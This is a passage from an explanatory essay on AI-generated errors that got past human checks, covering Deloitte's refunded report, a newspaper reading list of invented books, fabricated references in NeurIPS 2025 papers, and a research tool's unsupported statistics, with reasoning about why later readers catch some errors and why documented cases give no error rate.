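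Deloitte delivered a corrected version in September and maintained that its findings and recommendations had not changed. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published that version on October 3 and replaced it with another corrected version in February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

The department had demanded that Deloitte return the final payment of A$97,587.11, and CFO Dive confirms a refund of over A$97,000, about 22% of a contract originally worth some A$440,000. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that the Department of Finance was also reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, which put future work at risk.

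### A reading list of invented books

On May 18, 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times carried a 64-page summer supplement that recommended 15 books. Only the last five were real, according to CBS News. The others included *Tidewater*, a nonexistent novel attributed to Isabel Allende.

Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, used AI to produce the summer reading list and did not check it. King Features, a content distributor, sold the supplement containing the list to newspapers, and the Philadelphia Inquirer ran the list a few days before the Sun-Times did, PEN America notes. Willison (2025) quotes a report that nobody at the Sun-Times' parent company reviewed the supplement, and that the company had not historically reviewed inserts from King Features. Buscaglia told NPR that the paper trusts the content it buys to be accurate (*How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*).

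Deloitte's errors survived several reviews. This list probably received hardly any, because almost any check would have exposed it. Someone who looked up one title at random had a two in three chance of picking a fake. With two titles, the chance of finding at least one was

1 − (5/15 × 4/14) ≈ 90%.

Readers found the error. A book podcaster posted a photo of the page and the novelist Rachael King circulated it, according to Futurism. 404 Media then obtained Buscaglia's admission, which it reported in *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*. King Features fired Buscaglia, as Fortune (2025) reports, and the head of the Sun-Times' parent company published an apology on May 29. In it, she complained that the paper had become "the poster child" for what can go wrong with AI, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence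 the hard way*.

### Fabricated references in conference papers

Fabricated references have also passed peer review at machine learning conferences, where most authors and reviewers know that AI models invent citations. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, reported on 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's largest conferences. It found about 100 fabricated references in more than 50 of them. Several reviewers had read each paper, and many of the papers had several authors.

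Most authors had not disclosed how they wrote the references, so GPTZero inferred that AI had produced them. The conference responded that a faulty reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. This is a fair point when the reference is one of several in a background section, where reviewers also say they check least.

GPTZero searched a known set of papers instead of waiting for complaints, so its result, unlike the other cases, gives a rate. It confirmed at least one fabricated reference in slightly more than 1% of the papers. This rate does not cover real references that fail to support the sentences citing them.

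### Authors who leave the reference check to AI

Some authors now disclose that they did not fully check their sources themselves. In *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) studied how ChatGPT retrieves pages from a website their company runs. The AI model Claude drafted the paper. Watanabe and Nakayashiki write in a statement on AI use that they did not read the references in full and that an AI session checked the references against their abstract pages. Separate AI sessions checked the numbers, and nobody except the two authors reviewed the paper.

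An abstract is enough to confirm that a work exists and to catch a description that contradicts its main finding, but usually not to check a detail from the methods or an appendix. The risk here is limited because the paper describes most earlier studies in a sentence or two. Watanabe and Nakayashiki also warn readers to treat the paper's comparison with earlier work as provisional.

The disclosure describes a practice, and there is no sign that any reference was wrong. Human authors have long cited papers they had not read in full, usually without admitting it. Because of the disclosure, anyone who wants to reuse this paper's account of earlier studies at least knows to read those studies first.

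### A reader who worked at the company in question

Sometimes the first reader catches the errors. Freund studies employees at Meta, which owns Facebook. In *Experimenting with Perplexity's Deep Research*, she describes asking the AI search company's new research tool how AI might affect her job. According to the tool's report, which cited "leaked 2024 implementation reports", AI systems handled 92% of Meta's exit interview analysis.

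Few readers could have judged that claim from their own knowledge, but Freund could because it concerned her field at her own employer. She opened the source and found a technology blog article about AI-generated content in Meta's public apps, which had nothing to do with human resources.

The report's nine sources were all real pages, but none of its ten statistics was supported by the source cited for it. One statistic was attributed to a supposed Stanford study of human-AI teams, but the link led to an article on skills for human resources staff. Freund could not tell from her own work whether Stanford had done such a study, so she had to read the page.

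Freund was testing a new product, so she probably checked more than she would have in ordinary work. A busy colleague might have caught the claim about Meta, deleted it and kept the other nine statistics.

### Later readers as a second filter

The errors in the main cases reached people outside before anyone caught them:

| Case | Who handled the text before release | Who found the error | Main known cost |
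|---|---|---|---|
| CPS decision | The prosecutor; her chief confirmed the decision | The boy's lawyers | Extra legal work and court time |
| Deloitte report | Deloitte's team and the client's staff | An academic who knew the supposed authors | A refund of about A$97,600 |
| Reading list | A writer, a distributor and two newspapers | Readers | The writer's job and a public apology |
| NeurIPS papers | Authors and peer reviewers | A company with detection software | Doubt about the papers' references |

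Later readers can therefore catch errors that were passed on, and a large audience makes up for low individual effort. Suppose each reader independently has a 0.1% chance of catching an error. Five readers of an internal memo then have a 0.5% chance of catching it, while 1,000 readers of a public report have a 63% chance. Opposing lawyers are few, but each has a much better chance because they look up authorities as part of their work.

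These figures overstate the chance that a large audience will catch an error, because an error that looks plausible to one reader will probably look plausible to the next. A reader who notices the error also has to report it. Rudge alerted the media, and the podcaster posted a photo, but other readers may have noticed something odd and said nothing.

Readers caught these errors only after the Sun-Times had printed its list and the Australian department had accepted Deloitte's report. A correction may never reach people who read the first version, and the readers of a private memo may not be able to recognize an error in it.

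### Why the cases give no error rate

These cases prove that errors can get past several professionals, but not how often that happens. If a lawyer deletes an invented case before filing, there is no ruling for Charlotin to count. A faulty memo that stays in one office leaves no public record either, and neither does an error that every reader believes. Readers who catch errors at the start are probably recorded even less often than readers who miss them, since few write about it as Freund did.

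Fabricated citations are also overrepresented among documented cases because they are easy to prove. A supposed author can deny writing a book, and a search of court records can show that a ruling does not exist. It is harder to prove that a real source does not support a claim, although audits of long AI reports found far more of these unsupported claims than dead links.

Documented cases could make fabricated citations look more common than unsupported claims based on real sources, even if they are much rarer. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 documents contain fabricated citations and 10,000 contain unsupported claims based on real sources. If 10% of the first group and 0.1% of the second become public cases, the record will contain 100 cases of fabrication and 10 of unsupported claims.

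### Sharing without reading before AI summaries

People passed on material they had not opened long before AI wrote summaries of it. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar, Snyder and colleagues, 2024, Nature Human Behaviour) analyzed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. About 75% of the shares came from people who had not clicked the link first. Such shares were more common for politically extreme content and content that matched the user's politics.

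The Facebook users had seen a headline and perhaps a short extract, much as the reader of an AI answer sees a claim and a link. But the 75% figure doesn't measure how often people check AI reports. Sharing a news story with friends is quick and carries little risk for most people, whereas a prosecutor or consultant signs the document and may have to answer for it. Some of the Facebook users may also have read the article elsewhere before sharing it.
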